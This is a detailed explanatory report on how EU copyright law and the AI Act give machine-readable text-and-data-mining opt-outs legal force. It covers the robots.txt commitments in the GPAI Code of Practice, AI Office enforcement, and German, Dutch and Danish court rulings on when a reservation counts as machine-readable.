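# Machine-readable opt-outs with legal force, and whether they could bind AI behaviour

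## How a refusal written for machines gains legal force

A machine-readable opt-out is a notice that software can process, in which the owner of a text, image or recording refuses some automated use of it. Many such notices are only requests, which companies can legally ignore. European Union copyright law gives legal force to one kind. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works to analyse them by computer, which lawyers call text and data mining (TDM), unless the rightholder has reserved that use. For works on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. A company that copies a work despite a valid reservation infringes copyright unless it has another legal ground for copying it.

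The rule matters today mostly because companies copy works in bulk to train AI models. But AI systems also use websites for purposes largely unrelated to training, such as reading a page to answer a user's question or placing an order. Whether a legally backed notice could limit those uses too depends on what gives the existing rule its force.

### Software that visits websites

Bulk copying from the web starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. Search engines run crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies run them to collect training material. The operator of a website can address crawlers through robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of the site. Two lines are enough for a refusal:

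```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

The first line names a crawler, ExampleBot, and the second names the folder of photographs that the site's operator is asking it to stay out of. The file doesn't block access, so the crawler can still fetch the photographs if the company behind it ignores the request. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), the record of a conference panel on opt-outs, calls compliance "strictly voluntary". Any legal force the two lines have must come from outside the file.

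Two kinds of AI software visit websites for purposes other than training. In live retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or grounding, a chatbot's software fetches pages when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), a press release on a pending case against Google, describes how Google's Gemini chatbot gathers information from the web in real time to make its answers more accurate. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), an Advocate General's advice to the Court in that case, states that internet users now routinely use chatbots this way. The second kind, an AI agent, acts for a user by browsing, buying or posting.

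### A right, a permission and a condition

The legal mechanism begins with Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), which gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit the reproduction of their works, in whole or in part, by any means, even temporarily. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law.) A crawler that saves a photograph makes a reproduction, so the company that runs it needs either the photographer's permission or an exception in the law. Article 5(1) of the same directive exempts temporary copies, but only if they are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, serve only a network transmission or a lawful use, and have no economic significance of their own.

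Companies that mined data could not be sure that their copies met all of those conditions. Lawmakers gave this uncertainty as a reason for a new exception in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019). Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

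The definition of TDM does not mention AI, and Rendle, a London copyright lawyer, told the Rendle and colleagues panel that the legislators probably did not have generative AI in mind. National courts have still consistently treated the use of works for AI training as a form of TDM, according to *LAION Round 2*, a post on the copyright blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. The Court of Justice, whose reading binds all member states, has yet to rule.

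Article 4(1) of the 2019 directive requires member states to permit reproductions of "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining (TDM). It does not restrict who may copy or why. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a commentary on the provision, interprets it as covering every imaginable purpose, including commercial ones. *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, Mäkitalo-Saarinen's guide to the Finnish version of the rule, says lawful access includes access through open access policies, contracts and content that is freely available online, so an ordinary public web page qualifies.

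The permission has limits even where nobody has objected. Under Article 4(2), a company may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. The permission also covers only copying works and extracting data from databases. Unlike Article 5 of the same directive, which covers teaching, Article 4 makes no exception to the separate right to communicate a work to the public. A company could therefore lawfully copy a photograph for analysis and still infringe copyright by displaying it to its customers.

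An opt-out has legal effect because Article 4(3) makes the permission apply only if the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" where the work is publicly available online. The article gives machine-readable means as an example, but Recital 18, one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, treats them as the only appropriate manner for content publicly available online. For other works, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals are not rules in themselves.

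The recital names two places for a machine-readable reservation: metadata, which is descriptive data attached to a work or page, and the terms and conditions of a website or service. Metadata usually follows a fixed format, but terms and conditions are prose that lawyers write for people, and national courts have disagreed about when such prose counts as machine-readable.

The law requires a particular format for a practical reason. Germany's explanatory memorandum to its own version of the law, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, gives the provision two aims, which are to let rightholders prohibit the use and to let automated processes run automatically. Mining would not be usefully automated if an employee had to read the small print of every site.

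### Why the notice creates no new prohibition

A reservation restores the photographer's existing exclusive right to authorise copying, rather than imposing a new ban on the website's visitors. Article 4(1) suspended that right for one purpose, and the reservation ends the suspension.

A notice can restore the need for permission only where copyright required it in the first place. Recital 9 of the European Union's 2019 directive recognises that copyright does not protect mere facts or data, and that some text and data mining involves no reproduction, or only temporary copies that the 2001 exception already covers. A reservation does not make such mining unlawful. Recital 18 adds that a reservation for text and data mining does not affect other uses. Under Article 4, a site owner who writes "no AI of any kind" in a valid machine-readable form has therefore reserved only the right to copy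 for mining.

Copyright law used express reservations before 2019. Article 5(3)(c) of the European Union's 2001 directive already let member states allow the press to reproduce published articles on current economic, political or religious topics, but only where the use was not "expressly reserved". An editor deciding whether to reprint an article could look for the reservation and read it, whereas the expected reader of the 2019 reservation is a program.

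The newer directive entered into force on 6 June 2019, and member states had until 7 June 2021 to adopt national rules, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/790*. Some were late, including Finland, which Mäkitalo-Saarinen reports acted only in 2023, with a section of its Copyright Act that allows mining on two conditions, one of which is that no reservation has been made.

### Research organisations may copy anyway

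A reservation does not stop research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, from mining works for scientific research. Article 3 of the European Union's 2019 directive gives them a separate exception, which requires lawful access but has no reservation clause, and Article 4(4) leaves that exception untouched. Rightholders cannot get around it by contract either, because Article 7(1) makes contract terms contrary to Article 3 unenforceable. They may still take proportionate measures to keep their networks and databases secure. Article 7(1) does not cover Article 4, so it does not protect a company that signs a subscription contract with a ban on mining.

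Lawmakers treated research differently because licences could exclude mining even where researchers had paid for access, and the resulting uncertainty threatened Europe's standing in research. They also expected that an exception limited to scientific research would do rightholders only minimal harm. Research organisations may keep their copies for longer than companies can, for instance to verify results, provided they store them securely.

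The definition of a research organisation prevents the most obvious abuse. The organisation must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. Universities can still partner with companies, and research organisations may use a private partner's technical tools.

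### One photographer, four results

Suppose a photographer publishes pictures on a website open to everyone. A commercial AI company and a university laboratory each download all of them for computer analysis, which the laboratory does for scientific research. Whether the copying is lawful depends on who does it and on whether the photographer has made a valid reservation of rights.

| Who copies | No valid reservation | Valid reservation |
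|---|---|---|
| Company | Lawful under Article 4, if it keeps the copies no longer than the mining requires | Infringement, unless the photographer grants a licence or another exception applies |
| Research body | Lawful under Article 3, and under Article 4 as well | Lawful under Article 3 alone, if it stores the copies securely |

The reservation changes the outcome only for the company. The laboratory loses one of its two legal grounds but keeps the other, an exception that does not pass to anyone else. A company that later copies the same pictures from the laboratory makes new reproductions and needs its own legal ground.

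A Hamburg case shows how much can depend on whether an opt-out is valid. LAION, a non-profit organisation, downloaded a photographer's pictures while building a dataset that others use to train AI models, and used an existing model to check whether the pictures matched their descriptions. The photographer sued, citing a ban on automated access in the terms of the website that hosted the pictures. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court held that the research exception covered the copying. It held that the general exception did too, because the photographer had not shown that software could interpret the ban when LAION made its copies in 2021. Wolters Kluwer points out that the outcome under the general exception might differ for copies made after capable language models became widely available.

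### What follows when a company copies anyway

A company that copies works for mining despite a valid reservation faces the same remedies as any other copyright infringer, which the European Union's *Directive 2004/48/EC* (2004) sets out. A court can order the infringer to stop and, where national law provides for it, attach a recurring penalty to the order. An infringer who knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing must pay damages. The court may base these on the rightholder's lost profits and the infringer's unfair gains, or set a lump sum of at least the licence fee the infringer should have paid. The directive is not intended to provide for punitive damages, so ignoring one photographer's notice may cost little.

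The format of the notice probably matters at this stage too. If a company's crawler has collected a readable reservation along with the pictures, the company will struggle to argue that it had no reasonable grounds to know. A rightholder whose refusal is on an obscure page of a website has a weaker case on that point, even if a court accepts the reservation as valid.

### The parts a binding signal needs

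A machine-readable refusal is unlikely to bind anyone in practice unless it meets five conditions. It must be able to invoke or restore an underlying right or duty. It must be in a format that software can read. Someone must be obliged to look for it. Breaches must be detectable, and they must carry a sanction.

For copying to train AI models, EU law firmly establishes the right to authorise reproduction and the sanctions, but the format is much less settled. On 29 September 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on possible copyright measures, including for AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind a widely used set of open licences, replied in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed standard for opt-outs and that existing tools such as robots.txt were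 not respected. It added that those who want to comply find it hard to determine a work's copyright status and to follow the various mechanisms. It proposed a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

Article 4 by itself creates no separate duty to look for reservations. A company may choose not to check, but it then risks infringing. The EU's AI Act adds such a duty for companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market.

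Detection is harder still, since the copying happens on the company's own machines. Under the European Union's 2004 directive, a court can order an opponent to hand over evidence, but only after the claimant has presented enough reasonably available evidence to support the claim. Rightholders can fail at that first step. In the pending case against Google, the Hungarian web publisher Like Company alleged that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but Szpunar found nothing to support the allegation.

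Outside training, even the existence of an underlying right is uncertain. A chatbot service that fetches a news article to answer a question may well copy it, so copyright could apply. An AI agent that fills in a booking form may reproduce nothing that copyright protects. In that case, a line in robots.txt has no suspended right to restore, and some other law would have to create the duty to obey it. It is therefore an open question which of the five parts exist for AI behaviour other than copying for training, and the answer may differ between a chatbot that reads a page and an agent that acts on one.

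## The AI Act duty to detect and obey reservations

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, created the duty to look for reservations. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must in particular cover identifying and respecting reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", in the words of the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

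This is a public-law duty, so a regulator enforces it and no photographer has to sue. Article 53 requires a provider to have a working method for finding and obeying refusals, whereas a copyright claim depends on whether someone unlawfully copied a particular work. A provider without such a method breaches the Act even if nobody can prove that it copied a reserved picture. However, missing a single reservation may infringe copyright without showing that the provider's policy was inadequate.

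The reference to state-of-the-art technologies probably makes the duty stricter over time. A company that sells a model able to read a website's terms and conditions will find it hard to argue that no software can detect a refusal written there. But the Act does not list the signals that providers must look for. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* notes that the Act also doesn't specify what a copyright policy must contain, and encourages the industry to work this out in codes of practice.

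### Models trained outside the European Union

Many of the models sold in Europe are trained elsewhere, and Recital 106 of the AI Act extends the duty to their developers. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, which specifies one opt-out format, restates the recital's position that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply, regardless of the jurisdiction where the copying for training took place. According to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), the stated aim is a level playing field for developers based in the EU.

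The objection is that copyright is territorial. US law governs a copy made in California and may permit it as fair use, even if a European photographer has reserved their rights. Recitals are not rules in themselves, and Article 53(1)(c) requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law does not apply to copying in California, a company could comply with it and ignore every reservation when copying there.

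Defenders of the recital can reply that the AI Act regulates access to a market. EU law routinely sets conditions for products made abroad, and a duty to respect reservations could be one of them. The article's express mention of reservations gives this reading some support. The reply is plausible for the AI Act, but it does not help a photographer who sues for infringement, because a condition on selling a model in the EU does not make copying that was lawful in the United States an infringement under EU law. Szpunar addresses the copyright question in the pending Google case. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either question.

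### The Code of Practice, measure by measure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the duty into concrete commitments. Signing is voluntary. Independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders and published it on 10 July 2025, over two months after the legal deadline. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to pushback from stakeholders. The copyright chapter contains five measures.

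Under Measure 1.1, signatories write the policy down in a single document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary.

Measure 1.2 concerns lawful access. Signatories agree not to bypass paywalls and other technical barriers when they crawl the web. They also agree not to crawl websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.

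Measure 1.3, which covers reservations, requires signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as defined in RFC 9309, the specification published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. According to the Commission's reply to Parliament, the commitment extends to later versions if the IETF demonstrates that AI companies and rightholders can implement them. The file used to be a request, but for signatories, following it is now part of how they show compliance with a law.

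Measure 1.3 also covers other protocols that an international or European standards organisation has adopted. According to de Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post on a blog run by the technology industry association CCIA, it also covers protocols that are state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted and "generally agreed" through discussions at EU level.

Rightholders are also entitled to information about the crawlers. At a meeting of signatories on 17 July 2026, the Commission's AI Office discussed what signatories must publish about their crawlers and about how those crawlers treat reservations. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that signatories should also let affected rightholders receive automatic notices when this information changes.

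Measure 1.4 is the only one of the five that limits what a model does after training. Signatories commit to technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and to terms of use that forbid infringing uses. These commitments apply equally whether or not a rightsholder has reserved their rights, so a website's notice does not trigger them.

Under Measure 1.5, signatories name a contact point and accept complaints, but only about breaches of the chapter. An earlier draft let rightholders complain about unauthorised use of their works in training. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* reports that the experts narrowed the grounds for complaint in March 2025.

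The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had a separate measure on protected content that the signatory had not crawled itself, but the final chapter has no equivalent. The Code's crawling commitments therefore do not cover a company that downloads a ready-made collection of pictures, such as one a research body has assembled, although Article 53 and copyright law still apply.

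The Code can also require less than copyright law does. Slaughter and May made this point about the March draft, which required only "best efforts" to follow protocols other than robots.txt, while the duty to respect a valid reservation is absolute. The final version still has a gap. Signatories commit to following robots.txt and recognised protocols, but a court may accept a reservation in some other machine-readable form, so a company could comply fully with the Code and still lose an infringement case.

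### Who signed, and what they gained

Most of the largest American and European model companies signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Cooper (2026) in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no copyright commitments under the code.

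Many rightholders were unhappy for the opposite reason. EPC's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), backed by authors, performers, publishers and producers, said the Code and the accompanying documents failed to address their core concerns.

Signing a code of practice makes it easier for providers of general-purpose models to prove compliance. Under Article 53(4), as Clifford Chance explains, they can rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet their obligations until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, and the AI Office supervises them too. A signature does not bind a court deciding whether a particular copy infringed copyright.

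### What providers must publish about their training data

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's training data. Their closest substitute is the summary that Article 53(1)(d) requires each provider to publish, which must be detailed enough to be useful to people with legitimate interests, including rightholders. IAPP hopes the summary will let creators verify whether companies have honoured their opt-outs.

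Under the Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, providers describe public and private datasets and list the large public ones. For material from the web, they name their crawlers, give the period of collection and describe the content. They also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

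If a publisher's domain appears in the summary and its robots.txt refused the named crawler during the collection period, the publisher has reason to suspect a breach and perhaps the initial evidence a court requires before ordering disclosure. But the summary does not identify individual works or show whether the company checked for a reservation.

Most domains do not appear on the list. Providers rank sites by how much data they took from each, so a photographer's small website is unlikely to be included. Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI platform requirements pose challenges to rights holders* reports that rightholders in Denmark expect the threshold to hide sites in less widely spoken languages. The Commission recommends that providers answer requests about specific domains but does not require them to. The Danish Rights Alliance's *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into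 force* concludes that the template offers "limited enforcement options".

Compliance has been poor even with this modest requirement. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had published detailed templates, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that by late August many developers had still supplied only cursory information or none.

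### The unfinished list of agreed protocols

The words "generally agreed" in Measure 1.3 have little effect without agreement on which protocols to use. Rightholders use many formats, and Wolters Kluwer describes the landscape as fragmented. On 1 December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to identify the protocols that providers must respect. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* records that it closed on 23 January 2026, two weeks later than first planned.

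A 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office catalogued the technical measures rightholders already use. Open Future (2026) quotes the Commission's plan to combine that study with the consultation responses into a first list of solutions. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*, officials wanted solutions that were state of the art, technically practical and widely used across the cultural and creative sectors. The Commission would then hold workshops to seek general agreement. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* adds that the Commission intended to review the published list at least every two years.

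*AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary of the results by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, describes "strong disagreement" and an evaluation of seven protocols. The Commission held a first workshop on 2 June 2026 and had published a report on it by 10 June, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). Participants at the workshop also disagreed, and de Champris reports that the Commission then delayed the second one.

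One dispute concerns notices stored inside a file. In its feedback after the workshop, CEPIC asked the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, a set of descriptive fields that has carried rights information inside picture files for more than 20 years. De Champris objects to such proposals, arguing that metadata can be altered, is routinely stripped and cannot reliably establish who owns a work. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. A photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's website does not control that site's robots.txt, so a notice in the file may be the only one available. However, if the newspaper's software deletes the metadata, crawlers will not find that notice.

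De Champris objects that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops and argues that it should leave the choice to international standards bodies such as the IETF.

In July 2026 the Commission told Parliament that the process was still under way, and it does not appear to have published a list by early December. Until it does, robots.txt remains the only protocol that the Code names. The Commission is finishing a study of a central registry, which would identify works by digital fingerprints computed from their content. These fingerprints would not depend on where a copy is stored or whether its metadata has survived.

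### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of models that reached the market on or after 2 August 2025 have owed these duties since that date, but nobody could enforce them until the AI Office, part of the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

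The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also require a company to withdraw a model from the market, as 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can also restrict access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

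The AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, seems to have left the copyright duties unchanged. The changes that 高 lists are later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems and new bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, soon after it gained the power to send them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv says that the Commission asked these companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.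 If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not replying.

A request for information is only an early step towards a penalty, and by early December 2026 the Commission had apparently announced no fine and no finding that a provider had ignored reservations. The Commission also has to divide its attention between reservations and safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

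Cases may therefore take years, and draft procedural rules would allow for that. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

### A lawsuit or a regulator

A photographer who suspects that an AI company ignored a reservation can sue for infringement, complain to the AI Office, or do both. The Office has opened a complaint tool, reportedly available to any person or company.

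| | Infringement claim | AI Office supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Anyone who copies a reserved work without another legal ground | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market |
| What is at issue | One or more particular copies | The provider's policy, its application and the public summary |
| Access to evidence | Court-ordered disclosure, after initial evidence from the claimant | Formal requests and access to the model |
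| Training outside the EU | Doubtful, because copyright is territorial | Covered according to recital 106, though no court has confirmed it |
| Result | An order to stop, and damages for the rightholder | Corrective measures, fines or withdrawal of the model |

The Office's main advantage is its access to evidence. It can ask any provider how its crawlers work without first proving that the provider copied anything. It can also have a faulty crawler corrected, which benefits thousands of sites whose owners would never sue.

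The AI Office cannot settle an individual photographer's case. Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the Office should monitor compliance without assessing training data work by work. Any fine goes to the public budget, and only a court can award the photographer damages. A court can also act against companies that the Act's copyright duty does not cover, such as a firm that compiles datasets but sells no model.

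The two routes also differ when a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question. A rightholder can ask a court whether that copy was lawful, whoever runs the chatbot. The AI Office can act only against a model provider, and the Code gives it little basis for doing so here, because the crawling measures concern data that signatories gather for text and data mining and for training their models. Article 53(1)(c) is wider because it refers to EU copyright law as a whole. It could support a demand that the provider's policy also cover live retrieval, but only to the extent that copyright restricts such copying.

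## National court rulings on what counts as machine-readable

The AI Office can check whether a company looks for reservations, but only a court can decide whether a particular notice is valid. For works on the open web, validity usually depends on whether the notice is machine-readable, a term the 2019 directive does not define. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark ruled on its meaning five times between September 2024 and May 2026.

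The rulings apply two tests. Under the detection test, a reservation is machine-readable if software can find and copy the words. Under the interpretation test, software must also be able to work out that the words forbid mining, and leave the work alone as a result. A program from 2021 could easily save a sentence such as "Nobody may collect these pictures by automated means", but few programs, if any, could have worked out what it meant for pictures elsewhere on the site. Only one of the five courts held that detection was enough, and a higher court has overturned its ruling.

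### The clause on the stock agency's website

Two of the rulings come from the Hamburg dispute between LAION and the photographer Robert Kneschke. LAION's dataset lists the web addresses and descriptions of 5.85 billion pictures but does not contain the pictures. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a court press release, LAION built the dataset in the second half of 2021 by taking the addresses from an existing American dataset, downloading the pictures and dropping those that did not match their descriptions well enough.

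One of the pictures was a photograph by Kneschke on a stock photo agency's website. Dalloz Actualité (2024), which published the judgment in German, gives the address as bigstockphoto.com. LAION downloaded the public, watermarked preview, not the unwatermarked version that the agency sold.

The agency's refusal was item 18 in a list of prohibitions on a separate page about usage. The item, as quoted by the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, forbade visitors to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like to access the website". The ban applied to all content on the site and to any purpose, including downloading, indexing, scraping and caching. The text was in English, had been online since at least 13 January 2021, and did not mention text and data mining.

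### Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed photographer Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 because the research exception covered the download, so the judges did not have to decide whether item 18 was valid. In non-binding remarks, they nevertheless leaned towards his view that it was. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) includes an English translation of their reasoning.

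The judges took "machine-readable" to mean that a machine can comprehend the text, because the German legislature wanted crawlers to be able to check for reservations automatically. They were inclined to accept a reservation written only in ordinary language, although they acknowledged that most legal writers seemed to disagree. In their view, whether such a reservation was good enough would always depend on the technology available at the time of copying.

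The judges cited the AI Act's reference to state-of-the-art technologies, which in their view clearly include AI systems that understand prose. This argument helps a rightholder more against a model provider today than against LAION, which copied the picture three years before the Act.

The judges also saw a contradiction in letting companies use the exception to build ever better text-reading models while excusing them from using such models to read a refusal. This argument is persuasive against a large AI developer, but less so against a small company that mines property listings with a simple script, and the same exception covers both.

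Critics had called the court's approach circular because software that searches prose for refusals is analysing text, so it would seem to need the exception before it can check whether the exception applies. The judges answered that copyright restricts copying, not analysis. A crawler could check a page while making only transient copies, which a different exception already allows.

Another objection relied on a 2019 EU directive on public-sector information, where "machine-readable" implies that software can easily recognise the content. The judges doubted that this meaning applied to copyright, because the public-sector directive deals only with authorities' obligations to the public, whereas the copyright rule has to balance the interests of those who mine works against those of the owners. They noted that recital 18 of the copyright directive requires the opt-out to be made in an appropriate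 manner, not the simplest possible one.

LAION also objected that item 18 was older than the German exception, which took effect only in June 2021, and so could not have been written with it in mind. The judges considered this irrelevant. They also thought that a single ban could cover every work on a website, and that Kneschke could probably rely on a reservation made by his agency.

He cited services that were available in 2023 but had not shown that suitable software existed in 2021. The judges nevertheless saw signs that LAION had the means, because its software had to process the content of the picture descriptions. This inference is doubtful, since a program that scores how well a caption fits a photograph may not be able to work out which pictures a contractual ban on another page covers.

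### Amsterdam District Court, late 2024

DPG Media v HowardsHome was a dispute between news publishers and a media-monitoring company. According to *LAION Round 2* (Keller 2025), an analysis for Open Future, the Amsterdam District Court held that the directive does not prescribe one technical standard for reservations, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process them. The publishers failed to prove they had made such a reservation, so HowardsHome could rely on the TDM exception.

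To "process" means more than to detect, though how much more is unclear. González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, an article for the law firm Garrigues, places the ruling close to the interpretation test. Neither this case nor the Danish dispute involved AI training. But Article 4 applies to any automated analysis, so rulings about news monitoring or rental listings also matter to AI companies.

### Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025

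ReData sells information about the property market, some of which it had scraped from listings on BoligPortal, a Danish rental housing website. Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S* reports that BoligPortal proved the scraping by posting fake data on its own site. This method suits cases where the defendant sells the data it has collected, but it would be harder to use against a company that trains a model and never shows anyone the training data.

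BoligPortal relied mainly on the database right, an EU right that protects the investment in a collection of data even if copyright does not protect the individual entries. According to BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*, the court found that ReData had extracted and used a substantial part of the database. The TDM exception also covers extraction from databases, so ReData could still win if BoligPortal had made no valid reservation.

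BoligPortal's general data and privacy policy, linked at the bottom of the front page, expressly prohibited crawling, scraping, and text and data mining. The company had left its robots.txt file open because it wanted search engines to keep visiting the site.

The court accepted the policy as a valid reservation on 22 October 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)*, the court reasoned that both people and automated systems could read the text because it was part of the site's HTML code. The court issued a preliminary injunction that barred ReData from scraping the site and from using the data it already had. It declined to order deletion because the proceedings were only preliminary.

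This is the detection test in its purest form, and its weakness is that practically all web pages are written in HTML. If being in HTML is enough to make text machine-readable, practically every written refusal on the web qualifies, and the directive's reference to machine-readable means adds almost nothing. Keller likewise criticises the court for effectively equating being online with being machine-readable.

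### Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025

Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The Higher Regional Court agreed that the research exception covered LAION's download, which was enough to decide the case. It also considered the general exception, which required it to rule on item 18. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) suggests that the judges considered the general exception to make their judgment harder to overturn.

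The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht sided with the photographer on who may make a reservation. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the agency's reservation counted as his because he had used the agency to market his pictures. Freshfields adds that even an agency with a non-exclusive licence can make a reservation if the author consents. Many photographers publish only through agencies, so without this rule they might have no practical way to opt out.

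The reservation failed because of its form. The court held that software must be able to capture and interpret the text, so that an automated process leaves out the reserved content. It relied mainly on the German legislature's stated aim that mining should be automatic. It did not prescribe a format or permanently rule out ordinary language. Kneschke lost because he had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could interpret item 18.

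The wording of the item contributed to that result. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that a general ban on automated access was broad enough to cover LAION's download. The failure to mention text and data mining therefore did not by itself make the ban ineffective, but a program would have had to infer the ban on mining from more general words. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports the court's view that software with the necessary comprehension did not exist in 2021. An express ban on text and data mining would presumably have been easier for software to recognise.

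The two Hamburg courts differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both required that software be able to understand the refusal using the technology of 2021, and both found that Kneschke had not proved what that technology could do. The lower court did not have to decide the point, but speculated that LAION's own software might have been able to understand the refusal. The higher court had to decide, and ruled against Kneschke because he lacked proof.

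### Danish Eastern High Court, May 2026

ReData also appealed, and on 12 May 2026 the Eastern High Court lifted the injunction. It held that BoligPortal's policy was not a valid reservation, so ReData could rely on the exception. Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)* describes a test much like the one from Hamburg. Under this test, a machine must be able to interpret the refusal as well as capture it, so that the automated processes typically used in scraping recognise the refusal and do not use the content.

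The Danish ruling goes further than the German one because it rejected BoligPortal's opt-out even though the policy expressly named text and data mining, which left a program far less to infer than item 18 did. The scraping was also more recent, and BoligPortal asked for the injunction in 2025, when software that could read such a policy was widely available.

The reason may be the words "typically used". A language model could probably have understood BoligPortal's policy in 2025, but ordinary scraping tools don't use one before collecting a page. Unlike the Hamburg judges, who asked what software could do at the time, the Danish judges asked what scraping software normally does. The ruling is not a final decision on the merits, because the proceedings concerned a preliminary injunction.

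### Why the date of copying matters

The year makes no difference under the detection test, because software has been able to save the text of a web page since the web began. Under the interpretation test, the answer changes as software improves, so an unedited sentence that was not a valid reservation in 2021 may have become one by 2025.

The Hamburg appeal ruling therefore offers little guidance on recent copying, and Keller doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion if the same facts dated from 2025.

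A company also cannot rely on the ruling just because it uses LAION's dataset. The dataset lists the pictures' addresses, so anyone who wants to train a model on the pictures has to download them again. LAION won over a copy it made in 2021. If a company downloaded Kneschke's photograph from the agency's site in 2026, a German court would have to consider what software could interpret in 2026.

The courts have not agreed whether to judge machine-readability by the best system that exists anywhere, the company's own tools, or the tools that scrapers normally use. The Hamburg Regional Court gave some weight to what LAION could do, while the Eastern High Court looked at typical scraping processes. If a large AI developer and a two-person market research company both copied from a site whose terms state in clear prose that mining is forbidden, the refusal might bind only the developer under a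 test based on each company's own tools, and would probably bind neither yet under a test based on typical tools.

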